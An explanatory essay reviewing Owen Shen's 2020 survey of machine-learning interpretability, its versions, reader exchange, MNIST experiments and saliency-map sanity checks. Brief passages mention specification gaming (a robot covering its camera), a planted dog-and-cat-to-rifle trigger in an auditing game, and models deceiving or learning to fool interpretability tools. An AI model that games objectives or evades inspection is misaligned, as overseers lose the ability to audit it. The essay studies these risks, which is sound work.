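# Owen Shen's 2020 survey "Interpretability in ML: A Broad Overview"

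## The survey and its reasons for wanting explanations

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to help people understand how models work and why they give one output rather than another. A machine learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, in a way that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the rule the finished model follows. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers from the layer below, weighted by parameters, and passes the sum through a simple function. MNIST, a standard practice problem for such models, is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels. The model has to name the digit in each image.

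Someone who looks inside a trained network to see how it tells a 3 from an 8 finds only the parameters. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares them to a compiled program, which a person has to reverse-engineer to understand.

In the summer of 2020 Owen Shen, a computer science student at UC San Diego, wrote *Interpretability in ML*, an introduction for newcomers to methods for understanding machine learning models. He posted it under the name lifelonglearner on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in the risks of AI. The survey explains why the subject matters, turns the field's competing definitions into plain questions to ask about a model, and shows the results of trying several methods on MNIST.

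### Three versions in four months

Shen published the material three times, and the differences slightly affect what he can be taken to have argued. On 20 July 2020 he posted *Operationalizing Interpretability*, a quick list of questions, and promised to add code and citations later. Six of the questions restate a classification by the researcher Zachary Lipton, and fourteen more are a mixture of Shen's own and others from Lipton. The list gives no reasons for wanting interpretability. Shen ends with three discouraging studies of people using explanations, then says the results were not so bad from a safety point of view, since the people using the tools would hopefully know what the output meant.

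The full survey followed on 4 August. Shen had tried to post it the week before, but a bug seems to have hidden it. It adds the reasons, the MNIST experiments and a section on how to test explanations. It also gives short answers to eleven of the fourteen further questions, which Shen warns are "not well-researched". Shen dropped the questions about which inputs the model is well defined for, how much context it has, and how easily people could game it after deployment. It's a pity that Shen dropped the last of these, because the remaining eleven hardly cover gaming. Shen also cut the reassurance about safety, though it soon came back in the comments.

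On 21 November The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an edited version, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*. It cuts the further questions and adds a conclusion on how to get developers to adopt methods whose drawbacks appear before their benefits. The prose is smoother, but the editing removed at least one admission of uncertainty. In the August LessWrong post, Shen says he is "less familiar with these kinds of results" when discussing what theory can guarantee about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The magazine version replaces this with a statement that a full overview would be beyond the essay's scope. The August post is therefore the better guide to how sure Shen was of a given point.

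That post received 53 points from readers' votes and five comments, while the July list had received 20 points and no comments. At least one group used the survey for teaching. Quintin Pope chose it for a Friday video call of Oregon State University's alignment reading group and told newcomers they were welcome in an undated announcement, *Alignment Reading Group*. Shen later wrote a much larger review with Peter Hase of UNC Chapel Hill, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (Hase and Shen, 2021).

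### Trust, safety and contestability

The August post gives three reasons for wanting interpretability, and ties each to a kind of method that might help.

Shen's first reason for wanting explanations is trust. For example, a hospital's doctors might refuse to use a model that diagnoses well because nobody can tell them how it works. Shen attributes this to a fear of "unknown unknowns" and thinks that methods aimed at transparency (understanding a model through its own structure, parts or training algorithm) could ease some of that fear. According to The Gradient, such fear can also slow adoption.

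This is the weakest of Shen's three reasons as he states it, because it treats distrust as the problem to fix. Distrusting a bad model is sensible, and an explanation that reassured the doctors without informing them would do harm. Shen knew this, since later in the same post he cites a study in which data scientists misread interpretability tools and trusted a model too much as a result. The doctors need their trust to match the model's reliability, and an explanation is useful to them only if it helps them judge that reliability.

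The safety reason concerns distribution shift, the difference that almost always exists between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a network learns to spot pneumonia from one hospital's scans, partly by reading a label that the hospital prints in the corner. It will score well in testing and fail at the next hospital. An explanation that showed which parts of the image mattered could expose the fault before the network was used elsewhere. Shen also mentions Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and a version of it in AI called specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Shen makes the modest and reasonable claim that explanations "could help diagnose these issues earlier"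 and leave more chances to step in. This depends on the explanation being right about the model. A picture that highlighted the lungs regardless of what the network was using would hide its reliance on the printed label.

Shen describes contestability as perhaps the most interesting reason for wanting explanations. Unlike the other two reasons, it concerns the person affected by the decision. As models make more decisions, people need to be able to appeal against them, and to do that they need a specific reason to dispute. An applicant whose loan is turned down by a bank officer because of a missed payment in March can show that the payment arrived. But if the decision comes from a black-box model (one whose working its users cannot see or follow), the applicant gets only a number, with no reason to dispute. Shen suggests that methods which split a model into smaller models, or set out a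 chain of reasoning, would give people something specific to challenge.

His one example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Because the vendor keeps its workings secret, a defendant with a high score can dispute the facts that went into it but not how the program weighed them. Shen says that this has brought "major criticism". The example shows why explanations are needed, but it is a poor example of a problem that interpretability research could solve. Defendants would be unable to inspect a secret formula even if it fit on a page, and the remedy for that is a rule requiring disclosure, not research on explaining neural networks. The research becomes necessary when the vendor has disclosed everything but the model has a few million parameters, too many for the defendant's lawyer to make sense of unaided.

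By Shen's account, the field had not got very far with that harder case. Near the end of the further questions he asks whether a model's results are contestable, and answers that "there are not many modern approaches which seem to have done this". The July list had defined a contestable result as one that rests on claims somebody could disprove. In August he describes the ideal as something close to an automated theorem prover, which would start from statements about the world and build an argument that the person affected could check line by line. He adds that systems which build explicit models of the world would help, because they would make their assumptions visible.

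The magazine version, published in The Gradient, omits all of this. It still gives contestability as a reason for wanting explanations, introduced with "most interestingly", but the edit cut the questions in which Shen admitted that hardly any method delivers it. Someone who reads only this version will therefore think contestability is a more realistic near-term benefit than Shen did. The need for it remains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names assessments where the law requires an explainable decision as one area where AI's opacity is an obstacle.

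### Explanations for whom?

Given where Shen posted it, the survey contains surprisingly little about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The topic comes up only in the short paragraph on distribution shift and specification gaming and in a remark at the very end. There, Shen says that the case that developers will adopt costly interpretability methods looks weak for readers "especially worried about competition, arms races, and multipolar traps" (in a multipolar trap, rivals push each other into an outcome none of them wants). Shen does not discuss whether a model might have goals of its own, or might hide them.

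That discussion took place in the comments below the survey, all five of which belong to a single exchange between Shen and one reader. The reader began with the survey's doubts about usefulness, saying that much of the work they had seen did technically interpret the model but was of no use to the person looking at it. The reader added that if usefulness is the standard, what counts as a good explanation changes with the context, and a general definition of interpretability is much harder to find. The complaint about usefulness has persisted. Five years later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying quickly, but that people in the field were still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

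Shen agreed about context and argued that, for AI safety, explanations can matter less to laypeople and more to "the people doing the technical work". He compared these people to good statisticians, who avoid misusing significance tests even though many practitioners get them wrong. This repeated the reassurance from July and added an analogy. The argument has some merit, but his own survey makes it hard to rely on, because the data scientists who misread their tools were not laypeople. One could reply that interpretability specialists know more about the pitfalls than working data scientists do, and perhaps that is enough. Shen did not press the argument. He said it was still an open question what an analysis "only useful for people who know what they're doing" would look like, and that existing approaches had many issues.

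One of the reader's two objections was that non-experts might also need explanations for safety reasons. If a system keeps adapting after release and nobody can automate the checking, its ordinary users are the people in a position to notice that it has made a decision for the wrong reason. Shen agreed, and said he had focused on experts because he had spent more time on the technical side. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, makes a more ambitious proposal for non-experts, a system that a specialist in some other field could question about a model's behaviour. It would answer in terms of that person's own expertise and accept instructions for corrections, without requiring them to learn how the model works inside. The paper is a research agenda, so it leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

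The reader's other, more fundamental objection was that the survey's questions did not clearly bear on what technicians would most want to know: whether the system is directed at goals, and whether training has produced a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one its developers trained it on. Shen suggested in reply that developers who used interpretability while designing a model might become confident that it was not a mesa-optimiser without ever asking "what our model desires". He credited this idea to Olah.

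### What safety researchers were asking for

Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) had presented Olah's views to LessWrong's readers the previous November in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger says at the start that the post is his own interpretation, but it came out of long discussion with Olah, who thanked him for it in the comments. The post lists four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

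Auditing is at the top. Before releasing a system, developers inspect what it has learned, and if they find that it has picked up a dangerous stand-in for the real goal, they discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger says this kind of auditing helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

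The next benefit is deliberate design, the idea Shen borrowed. Developers would choose how to build a model because they understood why earlier ones worked, rather than trying techniques on a benchmark until something worked. Olah also expected attitudes to change, as they would among people who had only seen bridges made by piling up wood. Such people do not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when one is missing.

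The remaining two uses are more speculative. Developers could reward or penalise a model during training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. But the model could learn to look right to the interpretability tool, a danger Olah and his coauthors had pointed out. Developers could also build "microscopes" instead of agents. They would train a network only to predict, study what it had learned about the world, and leave the acting to people. Olah thought this approach was unlikely to compete with agents but had not quite given up on it.

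Shen's paragraph on safety covers part of the first of these uses and none of the others. Contestability has no counterpart in Olah's list, which is all about what developers can learn. The larger gap is in how good the explanations have to be. According to Hubinger, Olah bet that with enough labour people could translate a whole network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. Olah contrasted this with most other interpretability work, which approximates what a network does in particular cases. Many of the methods in Shen's survey are approximations of this kind, although Shen also points to work by Olah and others on breaking networks into understandable parts, the beginnings of circuits research, and calls the progress "very exciting". An approximation that holds in most cases may miss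 the one an auditor is looking for.

A different gap appears in an essay that Robert Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak published in May 2020, about three months before the survey. They separate research questions, which people need to answer only once, from tasks, which people must perform repeatedly, quickly and reliably. "Is it optimal to tell the truth in a debate game?" is a research question, and a team can spend a year on it. Determining whether an AI will let people turn it off is a task, because people must check every new system, and a method that takes a year would be too slow.

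Kirk and colleagues then went through the main alignment proposals of the time to see what kind of help each one needed from interpretability. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Kirk and colleagues doubted that interpretability could say much about whether debate favours truth over persuasion, and left that question to game theory and social science. But they thought it might help the judge spot a lie. If the training example that most influenced a debater's current move was one where it had lied and won, the judge has reason to be suspicious, and needs an explanation of only that move. In other proposals, each AI helps build the next. There it may be enough to explain what changed between two versions, which could be easier than fully explaining either one. They were less enthusiastic than Olah about inspecting a finished model before release,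 because if the inspection finds that the model is misaligned, the developers can only train another one and hope it turns out better.

In some of these schemes, an AI helper inspects another model's reasoning during training and turns what it finds into a reward or a penalty, without any person seeing the explanation. Shen's survey doesn't allow for this, since its "final arbiter" of an explanation is how well people can use it. That is the right test when the explanation is for a doctor, a defendant or a human auditor. A tool that feeds straight into training could do its job even if its output were unreadable, but it would have to be accurate, because nobody would be checking that output for errors.

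## Getting an explanation from a model

Shen organises the survey around a classification from Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which tried to sort out what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Lipton's main division is between transparency and post-hoc explanation, meaning information drawn from a trained model to account for what it does. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it, decomposable if each part makes sense on its own, and algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. These are the three kinds of transparency. The four types of post-hoc explanation are text, visualizations, local explanations of single outputs, and similar examples.

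Shen says there are four post-hoc questions but lists only three, because he merges visualizations with local explanations. He also describes transparency as covering properties that "can be known before training begins". This description is not in Lipton and is mostly wrong, since a decision tree's checks and a linear model's weights aren't known until training has finished. It fits only the guarantees that come with a training algorithm.

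### Following a model by hand

A model passes Lipton's strict test of simulatability if a person could take the input and the parameters and do every calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers often cite linear models and decision trees as passing it. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no checks until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Shen repeats Lipton's warning that a model's size can matter more than its type, and gives the example of a tree with a billion nodes. Lipton also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, which can be small even when the model is large. If Shen's tree is balanced, it is only about thirty checks deep, so a person could follow any single prediction in a few minutes and still not understand what the tree does in general.

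Shen's own example is a linear classifier trained on MNIST. For each digit *c* it computes a score:

s_c = b_c + w_c,1·x_1 + w_c,2·x_2 + … + w_c,784·x_784

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel *i*, w_c,i is a learned weight and b_c is a constant. The model predicts the digit with the highest score. A reader can't make sense of the weights as a list, so Shen arranges the 784 weights for each digit in the same grid as the pixels and colours them, with positive weights in blue. The picture for 0 shows a ring around an empty centre, and the picture for 3 shows the curves of a 3.

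The picture is a nice demonstration of decomposability more than simulatability, since classifying one image by hand would take 7,840 multiplications. It shows that each parameter has a meaning, which is why Lipton discusses linear weights under decomposability.

Shen does not mention Lipton's warning that weights are fragile because they depend on which other features the model has. A model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether it also has indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often, a model without those indicators may associate vaccination with higher risk. The digit weights have a milder form of this problem. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so training can move weight from one to the next with little effect on the scores. The overall shape in Shen's picture is therefore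 more reliable than any single pixel. The picture for 3 also shows what separates a 3 from the other nine digits, which is not quite the same as what a 3 looks like.

### Two trees and a trade-off

To illustrate decomposability, Shen trained two decision trees on the same digits. One tree used five features he chose because people can understand them: the image's average brightness, the brightness of the digit's outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. The other used the 784 raw pixel values.

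| Features | Depth of tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five handmade features | 3 | 33% (training) |
| Five handmade features | 10 | about 50% (training) |
| 784 raw pixels | 3 | 50% (training and test) |

Parts of the handmade tree make sense. It answers 1 if the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, and near the bottom it uses corners to tell a 4 from a 7. In the pixel tree, it is not at all clear why training picked those pixels. Shen concludes that the trade-off between performance and interpretability is "quite apparent" in this simple case. In the version in The Gradient, Shen calls it "quite significant".

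The experiment does not support so strong a claim. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and each leaf predicts one digit, so the tree can predict at most eight of the ten digits. Since the digits are about equally common in MNIST, even the best possible tree of this depth would reach only about 80% accuracy. Both trees have this limit, but the pixel tree could choose from 784 features at each split, while the handmade tree had only five. Shen therefore changed both the number of features and their interpretability, and either could explain the 17-point gap.

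The depth-10 tree is more informative. It can have up to 1,024 leaves, so a shortage of leaves no longer explains its poor score. The five rough measurements don't contain enough information to identify a digit, but this finding applies only to Shen's five features. He could have added the number of closed loops, which anybody can understand and which separates an 8 from a 0 and a 0 from a 1. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of pixels and handmade features, or keep adding understandable features until the accuracy stopped rising. Shen's more careful remark that interpretable features "may not be the most informative for the model" still holds.

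Evidence from tabular data also counts against a general trade-off. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. Methods that add up a separately learned curve for each feature were among the best at predicting a number, as were methods that search for a formula. No method was reliably best at choosing between two classes. Billa and colleagues stress that training time rose significantly for methods that search for especially compact models. All sixteen methods are interpretable, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much better a black box would have done, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against the trade-off. Images are probably harder, because a single pixel means little by itself, while a column in a table is often meaningful.

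Billa and colleagues also sort their methods by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They put linear models under decomposability, as Lipton does, and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. K-nearest neighbours stores the whole training set and labels a new input by the labels of the closest stored examples. Shen likes this example because the model can hold billions of data points and still be easy to describe. He doubts that anyone can describe a neural network as usefully in one sentence.

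His other examples of algorithmic transparency are mathematical guarantees. The perceptron, an early linear classifier, will always find parameters that make no training errors if a straight boundary can separate the classes. Deep learning has few such results. But these guarantees are about the training procedure and don't tell us what the model has learned. For example, a linear classifier might converge to a unique solution that relies entirely on the label a hospital prints in the corner of its scans.

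### Training models to be readable

If only weak models are readable, one option is to train a strong model in a way that favors readability. Shen briefly gives two examples, which The Gradient moves to a footnote.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced tree regularization in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They add a penalty λ·Ω(W) to the error that training reduces, where W is the network's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Ω(W), they run the network on a reference set of examples, train a decision tree to reproduce its yes-or-no answers, and take the average number of nodes an example passes through in that tree. The penalty is small if a short series of checks can imitate the network. Shen describes the penalty as roughly the size of the tree, but Wu and colleagues chose not to count all the nodes because that could penalize a tree that is short for most examples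 and long for a few unusual ones.

Training works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, but this derivative can't be calculated through the process of building a tree. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's parameters, and use that estimate instead. They tested the method on speech and on treatment data for sepsis and HIV, with networks of up to hundreds of units.

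Shen hoped this would eventually produce a shallow decision tree that performs about as well as a neural network. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, decision trees trained on their own were noticeably less accurate than the regularized networks. The network still makes the predictions and the tree is a simplified copy of it, so a doctor who reads the tree is relying on the copy being right about the patient in question.

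*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds a neural-backed decision tree from an image classifier. The classifier's last layer holds one list of weights per class. The method groups the classes with the most similar lists, then groups the groups, until they form a tree with the classes as its leaves. Each branching point gets the average of the lists below it. To classify an image, the model computes a probability for every branch, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and picks the leaf with the highest product. An uncertain choice near the top therefore doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. Wan and colleagues then train the network further, with an added regularization penalty for getting the tree's answer wrong. The hierarchy comes from the grouping, and the extra training only teaches the network to use it, although Shen says that the regularization learns the hierarchy.

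The results seem to refute the trade-off, but the tree replaces only the network's last layer. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network scored 75.92% and its tree version 77.09%, while an ordinary decision tree built on the same network's features scored 64.45%. On the much larger ImageNet, the tree version lost 0.63 points. A user can see that the model chose "animal" over "vehicle" before it chose "dog", but the earlier layers, which turned the pixels into evidence for "animal", are as opaque as before.

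Recent attempts to explain language models can also be compared by how much of the model they make readable. Language models learn from text by predicting missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the 2025 OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the whole model readable. In a normal transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each unit then has so few connections that a person can trace them.

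They measured the benefit on 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

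Gao and colleagues estimate that models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of the same ability. Better engineering could remove some of this waste, but current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never catch up. They had also not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

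Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a much smaller loss in performance. Their Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, has an extra module just before the final step. The module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of contributions from concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine", plus a remainder. Some concepts were supplied in training, and the model learned others on its own. Because the final step is linear, each output splits exactly into a share for each concept and one for the remainder. The team trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power, and the gap in prediction error stayed small and constant.

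Like the neural-backed tree, though, the module sits on top of a large network that nobody has made readable. The concepts explain the model's last step but not how it arrived at them. In a shorter 2026 article also called *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the developer, Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model". The trade-off Shen saw in his trees therefore seems real for language models if one wants to follow every weight, but close to negligible if explaining the last step is enough.

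### Explaining one output after training

Post-hoc methods avoid this drawback by leaving the model unchanged. Lipton considers that their main advantage, and observes that people are interpretable only post hoc, if at all, since we explain our decisions without knowing how our brains made them.

A written explanation is the most natural kind to ask for. Shen found little research on it and says that Lipton offers only one paper, in which a system learned to play a game while a separate model learned to describe its strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. This training doesn't reward true descriptions over believable ones. Shen notices this problem, and the tests in the next section address it. But Lipton also discusses a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that explains its suggestions with words from product reviews. The system uses the same numbers to predict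 a customer's rating and to identify the topics of the reviews, so the explanation has at least some connection to the prediction.

Explanation by example shows which training examples the model treats as similar to a given input. Shen notes that if similarity means distance between the raw inputs, this amounts to finding the single nearest neighbour. He doesn't add that this method ignores the model, so it would give the same answer for any model trained on the same data. Lipton describes a version from Caruana and colleagues' 1999 work that compares the activity of the network's hidden layers instead. Two scans then count as similar if the network represents them in similar ways. Even so, the most similar example may not be the most influential one, and the judge in Kirk and colleagues' debate scheme wanted to know which training example had most influenced the debater's move. Shen thinks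 examples are useful but far from most of what we need.

The post-hoc method he tries on the digits is a saliency map, a picture of which pixels mattered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace the basic version to work by Simonyan and colleagues. Take a particular image x₀ and the score s_c that the network gives to class *c*. The value of the map at pixel *i* is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel:

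M_i = ∂s_c / ∂x_i, evaluated at x₀

In words, M_i is the rate at which the score would rise if pixel *i* became very slightly brighter. Software computes all 784 values in one backward pass through the network, as it does in training, except that training asks about the parameters and this asks about the pixels. Shen did this for a network's score for 3 on an image of a 3. White pixels in his map would raise the score if they were brighter, black ones would lower it, and the rough curves of the digit are visible. (He introduces the method as the derivative of the loss, the measure of error in training, but the experiment uses the score. That was a sensible choice, because the loss is nearly flat when a network is right and confident, so its derivative would be close to zero everywhere.)

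For the linear classifier, the derivative of s_c with respect to x_i is the weight w_c,i, so the map is the same for every image. It is the blue and red picture Shen had already drawn. A neural network is nonlinear, so its derivatives depend on the input. Wang and colleagues describe the map as a linear approximation that holds near x₀. Shen illustrates the contrast well with another image of a 3, whose map is visibly different, and Lipton warns that moving even one pixel may change the map a lot.

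The map can also misrepresent how much each pixel contributed to the score, because a derivative measures only the effect of a small change in brightness. In the linear model, a black pixel has brightness zero and adds nothing to the score, yet its derivative can be large. In a network, a stroke may be essential to the answer and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has levelled off and no longer changes as the stroke gets brighter. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's brightness fixes the first problem but not the second.

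Shen lists averaging, perturbing the input and local approximation as refinements, but he does not name LIME or SHAP, which were already among the best-known explanation methods in 2020. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model that approximates the original model only near that input. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It divides the output among the features according to how much each adds, on average, when it joins the others. Both can work without access to the model's internals, so they are practical for someone with a purchased model and a table of customer data. Without them, a newcomer reading the survey learns about local explanation mostly through images and derivatives.

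### Visualizing what a network has learned

Shen merges visualization with local explanation, which causes confusion here. Under the question of what was important to the model's decision, Shen includes a paragraph on Chris Olah, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and others, who published in the online journal Distill. Most of their work was about what the network had learned in general, not about any one decision.

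Their basic technique, feature visualization, is closely related to the saliency map, but it uses the derivatives of a single neuron's activity instead of those of a class score. These derivatives show how to change each pixel so that the neuron responds more strongly, and repeating the change produces an image of what the neuron responds to. Shen describes a progression from images of single neurons and layers, to maps of a network's activity, to "decomposing models into interpretable building blocks". Shen's paragraph does not use the word "circuit", but circuits research, which reverse-engineers networks into features and the connections between them, was already under way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had set out its programme on 10 March, almost five months before the survey, and a LessWrong post, also titled *Zoom In*, had recommended the article as soon as it came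 out.

Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their best example is a family of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, and they give seven arguments for this interpretation. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves, as do the real photographs that excite them most. When such a photograph is rotated, one neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next angle starts. The weights leading into a curve neuron are arranged along a curve, and neurons in later layers use its output to detect circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights by hand according to their theory and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. These checks are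 far more extensive than Shen's brief look at a gradient map, and they took thousands of hours on a single network.

They also acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They suggested either separating the meanings after training, which researchers now attempt with sparse autoencoders, or training networks that do not mix them, which Gao and colleagues attempt with sparse transformers.

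The results from those transformers also partly resolve Shen's one doubt about the Distill work, which was whether anything similar was possible for networks that do not recognise images. In one of the Python tasks, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and Gao and colleagues found a complete circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to determine what to copy.

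The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deep the nesting is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This explanation led to the prediction that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket where it needs two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability, whose weights the researchers had not needed to read. However, Gao and colleagues explained only three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. They acknowledge that some behaviour in much more capable models may have no simple description.

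## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Near the end of *Interpretability in ML*, Shen complains that researchers mostly check a saliency map by looking at it. If the bright pixels fall on the bird and not the branch, they conclude that the method works. Shen admits that he judged his own MNIST pictures this way. In The Gradient, he adds that nobody could look at a map for every output a model produces. A bigger problem is that someone can study a single map closely and still not know whether it has anything to do with the model.

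*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes this point with an edge detector, a standard tool that marks where brightness changes sharply in a picture. An edge detector needs no training and doesn't use a model, yet its output looks strikingly similar to the maps that several saliency methods produce for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. The outline of a bird seems like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird" mostly because the viewer already knows where the bird is.

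### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea.

For the weight test, they take a trained network and compute its map for some image. They replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until nothing trained remains, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time and leaving the others intact, with similar results. Their simplest example is a model with two weights:

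f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2

As with Shen's linear digit classifier, the gradient map is just the weights, (w_1, w_2). Replacing the trained weights with random ones might change the map from (3, −1) to (−2, 5), so the plain gradient necessarily passes the test here.

The label test compares an explanation method's maps for two networks on the same test images. One network is trained normally. The other is trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 8, until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It can do this only by memorizing the training images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If the two networks' maps match, the method can't be explaining how the images relate to their proper labels, because only the normally trained network had a chance to learn that.

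To avoid judging by eye, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps were. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which shows how closely two maps agree when each ranks the pixels by importance. They calculated it both with and without the signs that distinguish pixels that count for the answer from pixels that count against it. Two other measures compare local patterns and the directions of edges.

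| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses derivatives at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Passes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Fails |
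| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient as the image fades in from a blank, then multiplies by the image | Keeps its look, but the signs change |

In the most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a Guided Backprop map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made another map for the same X-ray. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist reassured by the first map would have been equally reassured by the second.

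Integrated gradients are harder to judge. For the two-weight model and a blank input of zeros, the method gives (w_1·x_1, w_2·x_2). (Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount, apparently by mistake, since the values should add up to the output.) If x_2 is zero, the second entry is zero whatever the weights are. The background of an MNIST image is all zeros, so the map is blank outside the digit, and the digit's shape is visible even when the network is random. In the Inception v3 tests, the correlation between the original and new maps, with signs included, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible for several more steps. Someone who checked the signs would notice that the model had changed, but most people would look at the shape and probably miss the change.

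Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges keep appearing. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The derivative at a pixel then depends on the filter and on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. In a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the map changes too. This happens even with a random filter, because it results from the network's design rather than from anything learned.

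Shen describes both tests correctly and reports that the gradient passes and Guided Backprop doesn't. But he then writes that Grad-CAM proved "sensitive to changes in the input, which is good", and the version edited for The Gradient keeps the sentence. The tests change the weights or the training labels and compare maps of the same image. This is probably a slip, but it reverses the point, since an edge detector ignores the model and is still extremely sensitive to changes in the input.

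### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the weight test can fail a good method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both a trained network and a random one respond to it, and a correct map for either should highlight it. The two maps may therefore match even if the method is good. ImageNet, the set of photographs used to train Inception v3, may have the same problem, since its pictures tend to show one centred object.

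Their remedy is to consider several tasks that the same image could belong to. If S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M, the effect of training on the map is:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here M_t is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original test is the special case with one natural task.

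Yona and Greenfeld designed new tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were damaged. For an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backprop map clearly differs from a random network's. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. The map covered both photographs when the weights were random, but only the espresso, the correct answer, after training. Guided Backprop therefore passes the test, as does the plain gradient.

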